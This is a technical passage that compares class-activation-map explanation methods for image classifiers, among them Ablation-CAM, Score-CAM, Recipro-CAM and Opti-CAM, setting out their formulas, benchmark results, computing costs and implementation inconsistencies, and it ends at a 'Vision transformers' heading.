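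A test by Fu and colleagues fits this reading. They used the L1 version of Ablation-CAM, which does not count strength twice, on VGG-16 and ImageNet. They replaced the top 20 per cent of the pixels with the average colour, to a degree that depended on the heat map, and measured the relative drop in confidence. A larger drop is better because it means the map had marked the decisive pixels. Grad-CAM scored 0.469, the L1 version of Ablation-CAM 0.484 and XGrad-CAM 0.491. Without the second count of strength, removal does no better than a well-averaged gradient. The two groups used different masks and different scores, so the argument is suggestive at best. It would be easy to settle the question by running both versions of Ablation-CAM side by side.

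Ablation-CAM shows no sign of an advantage over Grad-CAM on ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network. *CASE* (2025), which proposes a CAM method designed to be more sensitive to the class, compares several methods by removing the most salient pixels and recording the drop in confidence. It reports that on ConvNeXt its own method does significantly better than Ablation-CAM but no differently from Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ or Score-CAM. This is only an indirect comparison between Ablation-CAM and Grad-CAM, because each was compared with the new method. On VGG, three methods did significantly better than the new one, and Ablation-CAM was not among them. ConvNeXt's last feature maps can also be negative, so Ablation-CAM's results on this network may depend a good deal on what the software substitutes for a removed feature map.

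### What people made of the maps

Desai and Ramaswamy also asked ten people to compare the Ablation-CAM and Grad-CAM maps for 250 images and say which they found better. On average, a participant preferred Ablation-CAM for 130.8 images and Grad-CAM for 62.8, and judged them the same for 56.4. Excluding ties, participants preferred Ablation-CAM about two-thirds of the time.

This clear preference concerns how the maps look. The participants saw the picture and the two heat maps but could not know which pixels the network had relied on. They would naturally favour the map that covered more of the object, and the supplement favours Ablation-CAM for the same reason in its examples, which include an alligator, a bullfrog and a peacock. Eshghi and colleagues point out that a visually sharp map can be unfaithful, and that a faithful one can reveal an unwelcome shortcut in the model. The participants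 would most likely have marked down a map that revealed such a shortcut.

In a second task, which had a correct answer, participants had to identify the class that a heat map was meant to explain. They succeeded for 73.6 per cent of the Ablation-CAM maps and 65.4 per cent of the Grad-CAM maps. This tests whether people can recognise differences between the maps for different classes, as a useful explanation should allow. It doesn't test faithfulness, because a method that simply outlined the named object would get a perfect mark.

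Fu and colleagues ran a similar task and found no such gap. They fine-tuned VGG-16 on PASCAL VOC 2007 and chose 100 images with objects of exactly two classes. For each image they made a map for each class, sharpened with finer detail from another technique, and asked five people which class it highlighted. People could also answer "both" or "none", which counted as wrong. The success rate was about 0.709 for Grad-CAM and 0.700 for Ablation-CAM. With some 1,000 answers per method, a difference of 0.009 could easily be due to chance. They again used the L1 version, so the disagreement with the original result may come from the formula, the pictures or the small number of people.

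### The price in computing time

On a Titan Xp graphics card, Fu and colleagues needed 0.735 seconds per image for Ablation-CAM on VGG-16 and 0.021 seconds for Grad-CAM, which makes Ablation-CAM 35 times slower. The slowdown is far smaller than the 512 extra runs would suggest, because those runs involve only the network's head. The delay hardly matters for a single image, but the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set would take roughly ten hours with Ablation-CAM and under twenty minutes with Grad-CAM.

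The factor can be much larger with inefficient software. The PyTorch package stores the output of the chosen layer but not of the layers before it, so it may recompute most of the network for every feature map it removes. ResNet-50 has 2,048 feature maps in its last convolutional layer. These repeated computations are unnecessary for ResNet-50 because its head is linear, so each drop equals $w_k m_k$, which can be calculated from the classifier's weights and a single forward pass.

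## Score-CAM: masking the image with the network's own feature maps

Score-CAM uses the same feature maps as Ablation-CAM, but it changes the image rather than the network's internal activations. Wang and colleagues describe the procedure for an image $X$ and a class $c$.

1. Run the image through the network once and store the feature maps $A^k$ of the chosen layer, usually the last convolutional one.
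2. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the image by interpolation. Call the result $U^k$.
3. Stretch it so that its smallest value becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1:

$$H^k = \frac{U^k - \min U^k}{\max U^k - \min U^k}$$

4. Multiply the image by $H^k$, pixel by pixel. Where the feature map was most active the picture stays as it was, and elsewhere it fades out.
5. Run the whole network on the masked image and subtract the output for a baseline image $X_b$, which they set to zero everywhere:

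$$C_k = f_c(X \odot H^k) - f_c(X_b)$$

6. Pass these differences through a softmax over the feature maps, so that the weights add up to 1:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\exp(C_k)}{\sum_j \exp(C_j)}$$

7. Multiply the original feature maps, not the stretched ones, by these weights, add them up and apply the ReLU.

On VGG-16, Score-CAM needs 513 passes through the entire network to produce one heat map, one for the original image and one for each of the 512 feature maps. Ablation-CAM needs only one full pass, after which it reruns just the network's head for each feature map.

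### One region kept or one feature removed

Score-CAM hides all but one region of the image, whereas Ablation-CAM removes only one feature map. The two methods can produce opposite results when pieces of evidence interact.

In the earlier picture, either of the two clues is enough for full confidence, so removing one changes nothing and both get a weight of zero. Score-CAM's masks give both a high value, because each clue shown alone still produces full confidence. If the network needs both clues together, removal gives both a high weight and Score-CAM gives both a low value, because the confidence disappears whenever one clue is missing.

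Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022), in *Poly-CAM*, proposed measuring both. Their first new weight is the drop in confidence when the mask hides the region instead of keeping it, with negative values set to zero. Their second adds the confidence from keeping the region to the drop from hiding it:

$$w_k^{\pm} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(f_c(X) + f_c(X \odot H^k) - f_c(X \odot (1 - H^k))\big)$$

| Measure for one clue | Either clue is enough | Both clues are needed |
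|---|---|---|
| Drop when it is hidden | 0 | 1 |
| Confidence when it is shown alone | 1 | 0 |
| Sum of the two | 1 | 1 |

The combined weight credits the clue in both cases, at the price of a second run for every feature map.

Two dogs in one photograph are a common example of clues that can replace each other. Wang and colleagues show an image with several objects of the same class, where Grad-CAM concentrates on one object while Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM mark all of them. They attribute this to each object producing a high output when a mask shows it alone.

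Unlike an ablation weight, a Score-CAM weight describes the part of the picture under the mask and reveals little about how the network uses that particular feature map. Ablation removes one feature and leaves the others at the same spot intact, whereas a mask shows everything in the region, including patterns that other feature maps detect. Suppose one feature map responds to dogs' faces and another responds weakly to cats' faces, and both are active over the same dog. Their masks have the same shape, so Score-CAM gives both the same weight for "dog", even if the classifier counts the second as evidence against "dog".

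For this reason, Score-CAM does not reduce to CAM when the head is linear. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Grad-CAM does and call the gradient a natural choice, but they argue that their own measure of importance is better.

### The "false confidence" argument

Wang and colleagues use the example of the animal's head to criticize Grad-CAM. The example assumes that if Grad-CAM gives one feature map a higher weight than another, the region that the first map highlights should matter at least as much as the region that the second highlights.

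The argument assumes that a feature map with a higher weight should contribute more to the class score, which is wrong even for a method that makes no error. A channel weight measures how much the score changes per unit of activation, so a feature map's contribution also depends on how active it is. In the earlier example with a linear head, the feature map with a CAM weight of 1 contributed 2 to the class score, while the one with a weight of 2 contributed 1.5. CAM's breakdown was exact, with no vanished gradients and no harm from averaging, but by the argument's standard it would also show false confidence.

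The stretching in step 3 widens the mismatch. It discards the strength of the feature map, so masking the image with a faint map or a strong one of the same shape gives the same output, whatever their weights and contributions. A gradient weight and a masking weight are different quantities. The Score-CAM paper reports that counterexamples are easy to find but gives no count, and even a high count would show only that the two kinds of weight disagree.

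A fair test would compare whole contributions, meaning each weight multiplied by its feature map, with a measure of importance that neither method uses.

### Stretching a faint feature map into a full mask

Two feature maps can have the same spatial pattern at very different scales, with values from 0 to 20 in one and from 0 to 0.02 in the other. After stretching, they have the same mask and therefore the same weight. The second map's activations are weak, but its mask shows the region at full brightness. The effect on the heat map is limited because step 7 multiplies each weight by the map's original values, so the faint map adds a thousand times less than the strong one.

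Like Ablation-CAM, Score-CAM therefore depends on the scale of the feature maps. If rescaling a filter doubles a feature map without changing the class scores, the map's mask and weight stay the same, but the map adds twice as much to the final sum.

Subtracting the minimum causes a different problem when a feature map is active everywhere. Suppose its four cells hold 5, 5, 5 and 6. The stretched cells are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the masked image shows little more than the area around the last cell, and the weight depends on what is in that area. But the heat map uses the original values multiplied by that weight, so 15 of the 21 units of brightness go to the three cells that the mask hid.

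A feature map that is zero everywhere has no range to stretch, so the formula becomes 0/0. InterpretDL, a collection of explanation methods, checks for this case and leaves the map at zero. A copy of the Score-CAM file from *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch* that circulates on Hugging Face has no such check. The undefined value passes through the network and into the softmax, where the sum in the denominator spreads it to every weight. A single all-zero feature map can therefore make the whole heat map unusable.

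### Two softmaxes and an unclear recipe

The paper is inconsistent about how it uses softmax, which can be applied over the classes, to turn class scores into confidences, and over the feature maps, as in step 6. Wang and colleagues define $f$ as giving probabilities and describe the weight in the text as a "post-softmax" value. Their formal definition uses the difference $C_k$ directly as the weight. But their algorithm uses class scores, according to a comment in it, and then applies softmax over the feature maps.

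The choice matters a great deal. Imagine three masked images with class scores of 12, 9 and 6 and confidences of 0.80, 0.30 and 0.02. A baseline of zero gives these weights, scaled to add up to 1:

| Rule | First map | Second map | Third map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidences used directly | 0.714 | 0.268 | 0.018 |
| Softmax over confidences | 0.484 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Softmax over class scores | 0.950 | 0.047 | 0.002 |

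Softmax over confidences flattens the weights. Confidences lie between 0 and 1, so for any two feature maps

$$\frac{\alpha_j}{\alpha_k} = \exp(C_j - C_k) \le e \approx 2.72$$

A feature map whose mask gives full confidence can count at most 2.72 times as much as one whose mask gives none. With $K$ feature maps, every weight must satisfy

$$\frac{1}{1 + (K-1)e} \;\le\; \alpha_k \;\le\; \frac{e}{e + K - 1}$$

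For the 512 feature maps of VGG-16, these limits are about 0.0007 and 0.0053, while equal weights would each be 0.0020. Real weights will usually lie much closer together. If no masked image reaches a confidence above 0.1, the largest weight exceeds the smallest by at most 10.5 per cent. The heat map is then nearly the plain average of all the feature maps and looks nearly the same whichever class it is computed for.

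Softmax over class scores has the opposite fault. Because class scores have no upper limit, a few feature maps can get most of the weight. A feature map that scores 4 higher than another gets 55 times the weight, and one that scores 10 higher gets 22,000 times the weight. If 511 feature maps have equal scores and one more scores 6.24 higher, that one gets half the total weight. The weights also depend on the scale of the class scores. Doubling all the scores doesn't change the ranking of the classes, but it squares the ratio between any two weights.

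Either softmax makes every weight positive, so a feature map that counts against the class can get a small weight but can't cancel the contributions of other maps. If showing only the dog gives a confidence in "dog" of 0.9 and showing only the cat beside it gives 0.01, softmax over these confidences still gives the cat's feature map 41 per cent of the weight of the dog's. CAM could give the cat's map a negative weight, and the ReLU would then remove the cat. In Score-CAM, the ReLU has nothing to remove if the feature maps contain no negative values. Using the confidences directly as weights avoids most of the unwanted highlighting, since the cat's weight is then about 1 per cent of the dog's, but the resulting map still doesn't show evidence against the class.

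The published heat maps fit best with confidences used directly as weights. In Wang and colleagues' comparison on a picture of a dog and a cat, the map for "cat" covers both animals with "pre-softmax" weights but only the cat with "post-softmax" weights. In a similar picture, VGG-16 had a confidence of 49.6 per cent in "bull mastiff" and 0.2 per cent in "tiger cat", and each map again highlighted the right animal. Softmax over confidences would be unlikely to separate the animals so cleanly, because it can make one weight at most 2.72 times as large as another.

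Confidences would also explain the difference in the first figure. A dog's face can give "cat" a fairly high class score because the two animals look alike, but the confidence in "cat" stays low when "dog" scores higher. As with ablation weights computed from confidences, the map then shows the evidence for "cat" over the other classes.

Later papers mostly define a feature map's weight using the network's confidence on the masked image. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* defines the weight as the difference in confidence between the masked image and a baseline. *Reliable Visualization for Deep Speaker Recognition* (2022), which applies the method to networks that identify speakers, uses the confidence for the masked input without subtracting a baseline. Englebert and colleagues set the baseline's confidence to zero.

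Public implementations differ. InterpretDL uses the version with plain confidences, while the TorchCAM library, documented by Fernandez in *Source code for torchcam.methods.activation*, follows the algorithm. A comment in the TorchCAM code describes softmax probabilities of the target class, but the next line subtracts class scores.

| Implementation | Output for the masked image | Baseline | Softmax over feature maps |
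|---|---|---|---|
| InterpretDL | confidence | none | no |
| Fernandez (TorchCAM) | class score | the original image | yes |
| *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch* | normally the class score | none | yes |

Someone who compares "Score-CAM" with another method may thus be testing any of these. For example, Englebert and colleagues define the weight by confidences but took the Score-CAM code for their experiments from TorchCAM.

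The baseline in the table looks like a further disagreement. When ROOKLO, a GitHub user, asked about it, TorchCAM's maintainer replied that the author had named no particular image, so the library used the input itself, and that the author's own code later did the same. (The conference version of the paper does specify zeros.) In TorchCAM the choice has no effect. Subtracting the same number $b$ from every score multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax by the same factor:

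$$\frac{\exp(S_k - b)}{\sum_j \exp(S_j - b)} = \frac{\exp(S_k)}{\sum_j \exp(S_j)}$$

Without the softmax, the choice of baseline would matter a lot. Hiding most of an image usually lowers the network's confidence, so if the original image were the baseline, most weights would be negative and the heat map would be largely blank.

The colour that replaces hidden pixels matters under every rule. InterpretDL and TorchCAM apply the mask after the usual preprocessing, which subtracts ImageNet's average colour, so a pixel set to zero is brownish grey. The mask would have to be applied before preprocessing to produce black.

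### The original results

Wang and colleagues tested the method on VGG-16 with 2,000 random images from the ImageNet validation set. They blanked out half of the pixels in each image to measure Average Drop and Average Increase (the same score as Increase in Confidence). Their comparison included RISE and Mask. Mask is a perturbation method that uses optimisation to search for the region that matters most to the prediction.

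| Method | Average Drop (lower is better) | Average Increase (higher is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 63.5% | 5.29% | – | – |
| RISE | 47.0% | 14.0% | – | – |
| Grad-CAM | 47.8% | 19.6% | 0.357 | 0.089 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 45.5% | 18.9% | 0.346 | 0.082 |
| Score-CAM | 31.5% | 30.6% | 0.386 | 0.077 |

Score-CAM's Average Drop is about a third lower than that of Grad-CAM or RISE, and masking an image with its map raises the network's confidence in nearly a third of cases. Its lead over Grad-CAM is much smaller on insertion (8 per cent) and deletion (13 per cent), which depend only on the order of the pixels. The large lead thus appears on a test that closely resembles how Score-CAM sets its weights, since both mask the image and measure the network's output. The comparison has no insertion or deletion scores for RISE and doesn't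 include Ablation-CAM.

The localisation score is the share of the heat map's total brightness that falls inside the box around the object. The test used 500 images with a single box for the target class and excluded images in which the object filled more than half of the picture. Score-CAM placed 63.7 per cent inside the box, Mask 56.1, Grad-CAM++ 49.3, Grad-CAM 48.1 and RISE 36.3. RISE is at a disadvantage because it gives even irrelevant pixels a positive value.

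They also recommend Score-CAM for debugging. In one example, the network classified a picture labelled "bicycle" as "person". From the maps for both classes, they concluded that the network links the two because people appear in most of the bicycle pictures in the training set. The maps can show that the person in the picture supported the wrong answer, but confirming the reason would require counting the training pictures. In another example, fine-tuning raised a network's accuracy from 22.0 to 90.1 per cent and the heat map became more focused. They suggest that a noisy map may indicate a poor classifier. They also report that the maps change when the network's weights are randomised.

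Score-CAM's advantage over Grad-CAM disappeared in the next paper from the same first author, *SS-CAM* (Wang, Naidu and colleagues, 2020), which again used VGG-16 and 2,000 random ImageNet images. The Average Drop was 90.07 per cent for Score-CAM and 89.69 per cent for Grad-CAM, and the Average Increase was 0.60 and 0.65 per cent respectively. Their localisation scores on VGG-16 were also almost equal, at 40.10 and 39.95 per cent.

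Changes this large must come mainly from how the scores were computed. With an Average Drop near 90 per cent, the network hardly recognises the masked pictures at all, and small differences between methods mean little. The fall in the localisation shares is also odd, because this time the paper does not mention leaving out large objects, and a larger box should catch more of any heat map. It is hard to say which set of numbers is more reliable. At the least, the original margin depends on details of the test that the published formulas do not specify. Later researchers also found that Score-CAM's weights were far from Shapley values, a standard way of dividing a result among joint contributors, and that its results were weaker than those of rival methods.

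### SS-CAM, IS-CAM and other repairs

SS-CAM addresses noise in Score-CAM's maps, which Wang, Naidu and colleagues considered too diffuse. It borrows from SmoothGrad, a gradient method that averages over noisy copies of an image. SS-CAM(1) adds random noise to the feature map before using it to mask the image, while SS-CAM(2) adds the noise to the masked image. Both versions repeat this $N$ times for each feature map and use the average result as the weight.

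| Measure on VGG-16 | Score-CAM | SS-CAM(1) | SS-CAM(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Drop (lower is better) | 90.07% | 89.01% | 90.17% |
| Average Increase (higher is better) | 0.60% | 0.65% | 0.65% |
| Share of the heat map inside the box (higher is better) | 40.10% | 40.27% | 39.70% |
| Choices by ten people (higher is better) | 14.92% | 14.60% | 20.60% |

The first three rows show practically no gain. In direct comparisons of confidence, SS-CAM(1) beat Score-CAM on 49.8 per cent of images and SS-CAM(2) did so on 47.8 per cent. On two smaller networks, SS-CAM(1) gained 0.8 points in localisation on ResNet-18 and lost 2.5 on SqueezeNet. The paper reports insertion and deletion scores for a single picture of a dog, on which Score-CAM had the best deletion score and SS-CAM(1) the best insertion score.

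SS-CAM is clearly ahead only in the last row, and only in its second version, SS-CAM(2). Ten people without a background in the field looked at six heat maps for each of 250 images and chose the one they thought explained the object best. They picked SS-CAM(2) most often. Like Ablation-CAM's survey, this one measures how convincing the maps look.

The noise may be too strong. The paper sets its standard deviation to 2. After the usual preprocessing, pixel values run from about −2.1 to 2.6, so in the second version the noise is as large as the pixel values themselves. TorchCAM implements the first version and adds noise of the same size to a mask whose values lie between 0 and 1. Even where the mask should leave a pixel unchanged, the noisy mask value is negative 31 per cent of the time, which reverses the pixel's colour around the average. The network's input is then mostly noise, and averaging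 its outputs does not recover the output it would give for a clean image.

Smoothing also removes the saving in passes over RISE. With $N = 35$, the value used for the paper's example pictures, one heat map for VGG-16 takes 17,920 passes. With $N = 10$, the value used in most of the measurements, it takes 5,120, still more than the 4,000 that RISE used for the same network.

IS-CAM, short for Integrated Score-CAM, replaces the noise with a gradual fade. It applies each mask at several strengths, usually ten, and averages the resulting scores. In principle this helps when the output has already levelled off at full strength, because the weaker versions capture the rise before that point. However, the implementation that Fernandez documents adds up the fractions 1/10, 2/10, 3/10 and so on, and multiplies the masked image by the running total. The factors are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1.0, 1.5, 2.1, 2.8,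 3.6, 4.5 and 5.5, so six of the ten runs exaggerate the picture's contrast. This code takes 5,120 passes per image on VGG-16, and any comparison that relies on it tests the effect of the exaggerated contrast along with that of the fade.

ScoreCAM++ changes the normalisation that turns a feature map into a mask. Eshghi and colleagues group it with Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, and say that these methods often require a lot of computation or are sensitive to how the mask is designed.

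Unlike these three, Poly-CAM changes the heat map's resolution as well as its weights. Englebert and colleagues start with the coarse map from the last layer. They then compute a weighted sum of the feature maps in an earlier, finer layer, and divide each small block of it by the block's average. Multiplying the result by the enlarged coarse map gives a finer map, in which each block's brightness comes from the coarse map and is distributed within the block according to the finer layer. They repeat this process back to the earliest layers.

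They report insertion and deletion scores competitive with earlier methods and more precise localisation of class-specific features. The five VGG-16 layers they use have 64, 128, 256, 512 and 512 feature maps, which makes 1,472 masked images, or 2,944 with the combined weight, which needs one image that keeps each region and another that hides it.

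## Recipro-CAM and other variants that need fewer forward passes

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM test feature maps one at a time, so they need a forward pass for every channel. That means 512 passes for the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 and 2,048 for that of ResNet-50. Recipro-CAM tests spatial positions instead, so it needs only 49 passes for ResNet-50, whose last feature maps are 7 by 7. Other methods reduce the number of passes by grouping the channels, testing only some of them, or searching for all the weights at once.

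### How long the methods take

In *Recipro-CAM*, Byun and Lee (2022) timed several methods with ResNet-50 on an Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card, averaging over 1,000 images. Score-CAM took 2.04 seconds per image, Grad-CAM 0.016 and Recipro-CAM 0.014. At these speeds, Score-CAM would take 28 hours to process the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set, and Recipro-CAM would take under 12 minutes.

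Score-CAM was thus 127 times slower than Grad-CAM, but this factor varies a great deal. In *gScoreCAM*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) used an older card and a larger network, with 3,072 channels in its last layer, and measured 55.75 seconds for Score-CAM and 0.21 for Grad-CAM, a factor of 265. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) reports a factor of only about eight. The factor depends on the number of channels, the size of the network and how many masked images the card can process at once.

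The running time also limits what researchers learn about these methods. Even at a factor of eight, *SVD-Fusion CAM* leaves Score-CAM out of its main comparison, which it restricts to methods about as fast as its own.

### One position at a time

Recipro-CAM cuts the network in two at the chosen layer and works on the feature maps in between.

1. Run the image through the first part of the network and store all the feature maps.
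2. Choose one position in the grid. Keep the values that all the feature maps have there, and set all their other values to zero.
3. Run the head on the result and record the confidence in the class.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every position.
5. Stretch the recorded confidences so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. Arranged in the grid and enlarged, they are the heat map.

If $M^n$ is the mask that has a 1 at position $n$ and 0 elsewhere, and $g$ is the head, the value at position $n$ is

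$$S_n = \frac{y_n - \min y}{\max y - \min y}, \qquad y_n = \mathrm{softmax}\big(g(A \odot M^n)\big)_c$$

Recipro-CAM has no channel weights and does not sum feature maps, so it avoids a limitation of the common CAM formula, which uses a single number to represent a feature map's importance at every position.

Testing positions instead of channels saves forward passes only in late layers, where the grid is small. The first layer of Zeiler and Fergus's network has 96 feature maps of 55 by 55 values, so testing every channel there would take 96 forward passes and testing every position would take 3,025.

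### Occlusion at a deeper layer, turned around

Occlusion hides one place and measures the drop. Applied to feature maps instead of the image, with $g_c$ for the class score, it would compute

$$O_n = g_c(A) - g_c\big(A \odot (1 - M^n)\big)$$

Recipro-CAM does the reverse, since it keeps one place and hides the rest. With a linear head the two amount to the same thing. The class score is then a sum of contributions from the $Z$ positions, plus the bias $b_c$:

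$$g_c(A) = b_c + \sum_n e_n, \qquad e_n = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k^c A_n^k$$

Removing position $n$ lowers the score by $e_n$, and keeping only position $n$ gives a score of $b_c + e_n$. The bias $b_c$ is the same for every position, so the stretching in step 5 removes it. The term $e_n$ is the original class activation map's value at position $n$ divided by $Z$. If Recipro-CAM recorded class scores, it would therefore reproduce CAM's map apart from the stretching.

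It records confidences instead, which brings in the other classes. When 48 of 49 positions are zero, average pooling divides the remaining values by 49, so the scores for all classes are usually small. For $C$ classes with small scores $s_j$ whose average is $\bar{s}$,

$$\mathrm{softmax}(s)_c \approx \frac{1}{C}\,(1 + s_c - \bar{s})$$

Leaving the biases aside, the heat map is then roughly CAM's map for the class minus the average of CAM's maps for all classes. The confidences used to make it are tiny. With a thousand classes, a position that raises the class score by 1 and leaves the other scores unchanged raises the confidence from 0.0010 to 0.0027. The stretching shows such differences at full contrast, whether or not any position contains strong evidence for the class.

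When the head isn't linear, keeping only one cell produces a different importance score from removing that cell. Recipro-CAM keeps one cell at a time, so it then misses clues that count only in combination, as Score-CAM does. For example, if a fully connected head needs a wheel in one cell and a handlebar in another, neither cell alone raises the class score much.

The method has an advantage for regions that the head cannot use. If the head ignores a position, keeping only that position gives the same confidence as feature maps full of zeros. Call this confidence $p_0$. All ignored positions then receive the same value,

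$$\frac{p_0 - \min y}{\max y - \min y}$$

A map built from channel weights has no such guarantee, because a feature map that is active at both a used and an ignored position brightens both. But the value that ignored positions share need not be zero. Suppose the confidence is 0.2 for empty feature maps, 0.6 at the best position, and 0.1 at a position with evidence against the class. After min-max normalization, the ignored region gets 0.2 and shows up faintly. One extra run to measure $p_0$ would fix this, since $p_0$ could then be subtracted instead of the minimum and a ReLU applied to the result.

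The guarantee also covers positions in the feature maps, not pixels. A value in a late layer depends on an area of the image much larger than the patch it covers in the heat map, so a cell can be bright because of something next to that patch.

### Recipro-CAM's results

Byun and Lee tested six networks on all 50,000 validation images. They ran only their own method and took the other figures from *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, whose settings they followed. Their main measure, ADCC, combines three scores:

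$$\text{ADCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\text{Coherency}} + \frac{1}{1 - \text{Complexity}} + \frac{1}{1 - \text{Average Drop}}\right)^{-1}$$

Coherency is high if the method produces similar maps for the masked image and the original. Complexity is the map's overall brightness, so a map that highlights less of the picture scores better.

| Network | Method | Average Drop (lower is better) | Coherency (higher is better) | Complexity (lower is better) | ADCC (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
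|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 69.20 | 15.65 | 53.52 | 11.12 | 19.56 |
| VGG-16 | Score-CAM | 26.13 | 93.83 | 20.27 | 81.66 | 9.52 | 47.00 |
| VGG-16 | Recipro-CAM | 21.51 | 92.24 | 27.48 | 80.27 | 9.50 | 46.88 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 32.99 | 82.80 | 22.24 | 75.27 | 17.49 | 48.48 |
| ResNet-50 | Score-CAM | 8.61 | 98.12 | 42.05 | 78.14 | 13.33 | 54.16 |
| ResNet-50 | Recipro-CAM | 15.69 | 96.68 | 32.90 | 80.84 | 13.34 | 55.39 |

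Recipro-CAM has the best ADCC on five of the six networks, beating Score-CAM by 1.8 to 5.1 points, and trails it by 1.4 on VGG-16. On ResNet-50 the lead comes entirely from its lower complexity. If its complexity matched Score-CAM's and its other two scores stayed the same, its ADCC would be 76.0, below Score-CAM's 78.1. The two methods have almost equal deletion and insertion scores on both networks in the table, but Score-CAM is about three points better in deletion on the two ResNeXt networks. By these measures, Recipro-CAM's maps are about as good as Score-CAM's, and they take less than a hundredth of the time.

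The gap to Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 is harder to explain. With a linear head, Grad-CAM's map is the CAM map with negative values removed, and Recipro-CAM's map is computed from the same contributions $e_n$. If both methods used the output of the last block, the halved Average Drop must come from the softmax and the stretching, or from differences between the two sets of experiments, rather than from a better measurement of importance. The stretching alone could matter a lot, since it leaves moderately unhelpful positions partly visible where the ReLU would black them out.

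Byun and Lee also looked at pictures that ResNet-50 misclassified, including a photograph of spoonbills and mallards that it labelled "pelican" with 23 per cent confidence. Recipro-CAM and Grad-CAM highlighted a beak, which would explain the mistake, while Score-CAM's map was brightest on the surface of the lake. But on a picture of several bramblings, Score-CAM marked all the birds, while Recipro-CAM gave those on the left low values. Pham lists "not reproducible" as Recipro-CAM's limitation, although Byun and Lee published their code.

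### Testing groups of feature maps

*Ablation-CAM++* (Salama, Adly and Torki, 2022) still removes feature maps, but in groups. It first clusters the feature maps, then repeatedly splits each cluster in two to form a binary tree, and measures the effect of removing each subgroup. It prunes some branches, so it need not test every feature map individually.

Ablation-CAM++ saves time only by pruning. A binary tree that ends in $n$ single feature maps has $2n - 1$ nodes, so splitting ten clusters of VGG-16's 512 feature maps all the way down would take 1,014 removals, nearly twice as many as Ablation-CAM needs. With pruning, Ablation-CAM++ takes less than half of Ablation-CAM's time. The gain is modest, since half of the 0.735 seconds that Fu and colleagues measured for Ablation-CAM would still be 17 times what Grad-CAM took on the same card.

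Removing feature maps in groups saves time and can reveal important maps that single removals miss because other maps compensate for them. But it can also hide important maps. If one map in a group adds 3 to the score and another subtracts 3, removing the group leaves the score unchanged, and pruning at that point would discard both.

Cluster-CAM, which Eshghi and colleagues place in the same category as Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, also clusters the feature maps to save forward passes. Merging feature maps of the same shape loses very little in Score-CAM, which gives them the same weight anyway. Ablation-CAM can give them different weights, but not if it always removes them together.

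*Decom-CAM* (2023) replaces the feature maps with a few new ones. It decomposes a class-specific activation map into orthogonal components, which carry non-overlapping information, and keeps those that account for most of the variation. Each component then masks the image, as in Score-CAM, and a blurred copy of the image fills in the hidden parts. This takes only a few forward passes, but each weight now applies to a mixture of feature maps rather than to a single feature that the network learned.

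More recent variants use gradients again. *CF-CAM* (2025) groups channels by density, looking for places where many similar channels lie close together, and filters the gradients to make the maps more stable. *SVD-Fusion CAM* uses a single backward pass followed by a singular value decomposition, which breaks a table of numbers into its dominant patterns. Its weights vary with position, so it addresses the same limitation of the common formula as Recipro-CAM. Both methods avoid the long series of forward passes, but they do not directly measure what happens when something is missing.

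### Searching for the weights, or ignoring the class

Zhang, Torres and colleagues (2023), in *Opti-CAM*, do not measure the importance of individual feature maps at all. They start from some set of channel weights, build the heat map, multiply the image by it and run the network. Then they adjust the weights to raise the class score, and repeat:

$$\alpha^* = \arg\max_{\alpha}\; f_c\Big(X \odot \mathrm{norm}\big(\mathrm{up}\big(\textstyle\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\big)\big)\Big)$$

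where "up" enlarges the map to the size of the image and "norm" rescales its values. Every step takes a forward and a backward pass through the whole network, so the cost depends on the number of steps and not on the number of channels.

Opti-CAM tunes all the weights together, so it can find combinations of feature maps that work only jointly, which tests of one map at a time miss. But it needs gradients, which rules out deployment formats such as ONNX. It uses them to guide a search over many steps, so a single point where the gradient is near zero does less harm than in Grad-CAM.

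The more serious objection is that the weights that make a masked picture score highest need not reflect what the network relied on in the full picture, and nothing in the formula favours a small map. Opti-CAM largely outperforms other CAM methods on the classification measures that Zhang and colleagues consider most relevant, but measures such as Average Drop test nearly what Opti-CAM optimises. Zhang and colleagues also found that good localisation and a good account of the classifier do not necessarily go together.

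Eigen-CAM needs neither gradients nor repeated runs, but it solves a different problem. As *MetaCAM* (2023) describes it, the method computes the principal components of the feature maps and does away with class discrimination. Put the feature maps in a table $A$ with a row for each position and a column for each channel. The first principal direction $v$ is the mixture of channels that captures the most variation across positions, and the heat map is

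$$Av = \sum_k v_k A^k$$

This has the form of the common CAM formula, with $v_k$ as the channel weights, but $v$ depends only on the feature maps and not on the class $c$. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, Eigen-CAM therefore gives the same map for "dog", "cat" and "keyboard". The map often shows where the most prominent object is, but it cannot explain a class score, because the calculation does not use the head.

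*DiffCAM* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also does without the gradients of a class score. It compares the image's features with those of a set of reference images and bases each feature's importance on the difference. This suits networks that output a description of the image instead of classes. The map depends on the reference images as well as the network, so a different set can produce a different explanation.

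### Object detectors

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence, so an explanation has to concern one box. Feature maps and positions are the same as in a classifier, but a channel weight for "dog" brightens every dog in the picture, including those in other boxes. Setting a feature map to zero may also move the box or make it vanish, so the method needs a rule for choosing which new box to compare with the old one.

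In *Efficient and Concise Explanations for Object Detection with Gaussian-Class Activation Mapping Explainer*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues address the first difficulty by multiplying the activation maps by a Gaussian kernel, a smooth bump centred on the detected object. This confines the heat map to the area around the box, which makes good localisation partly automatic but also fades out any distant context the detector may have used. *Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM* (2024) adapts Grad-CAM to detectors by making it sensitive to location too.

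### Vision transformers

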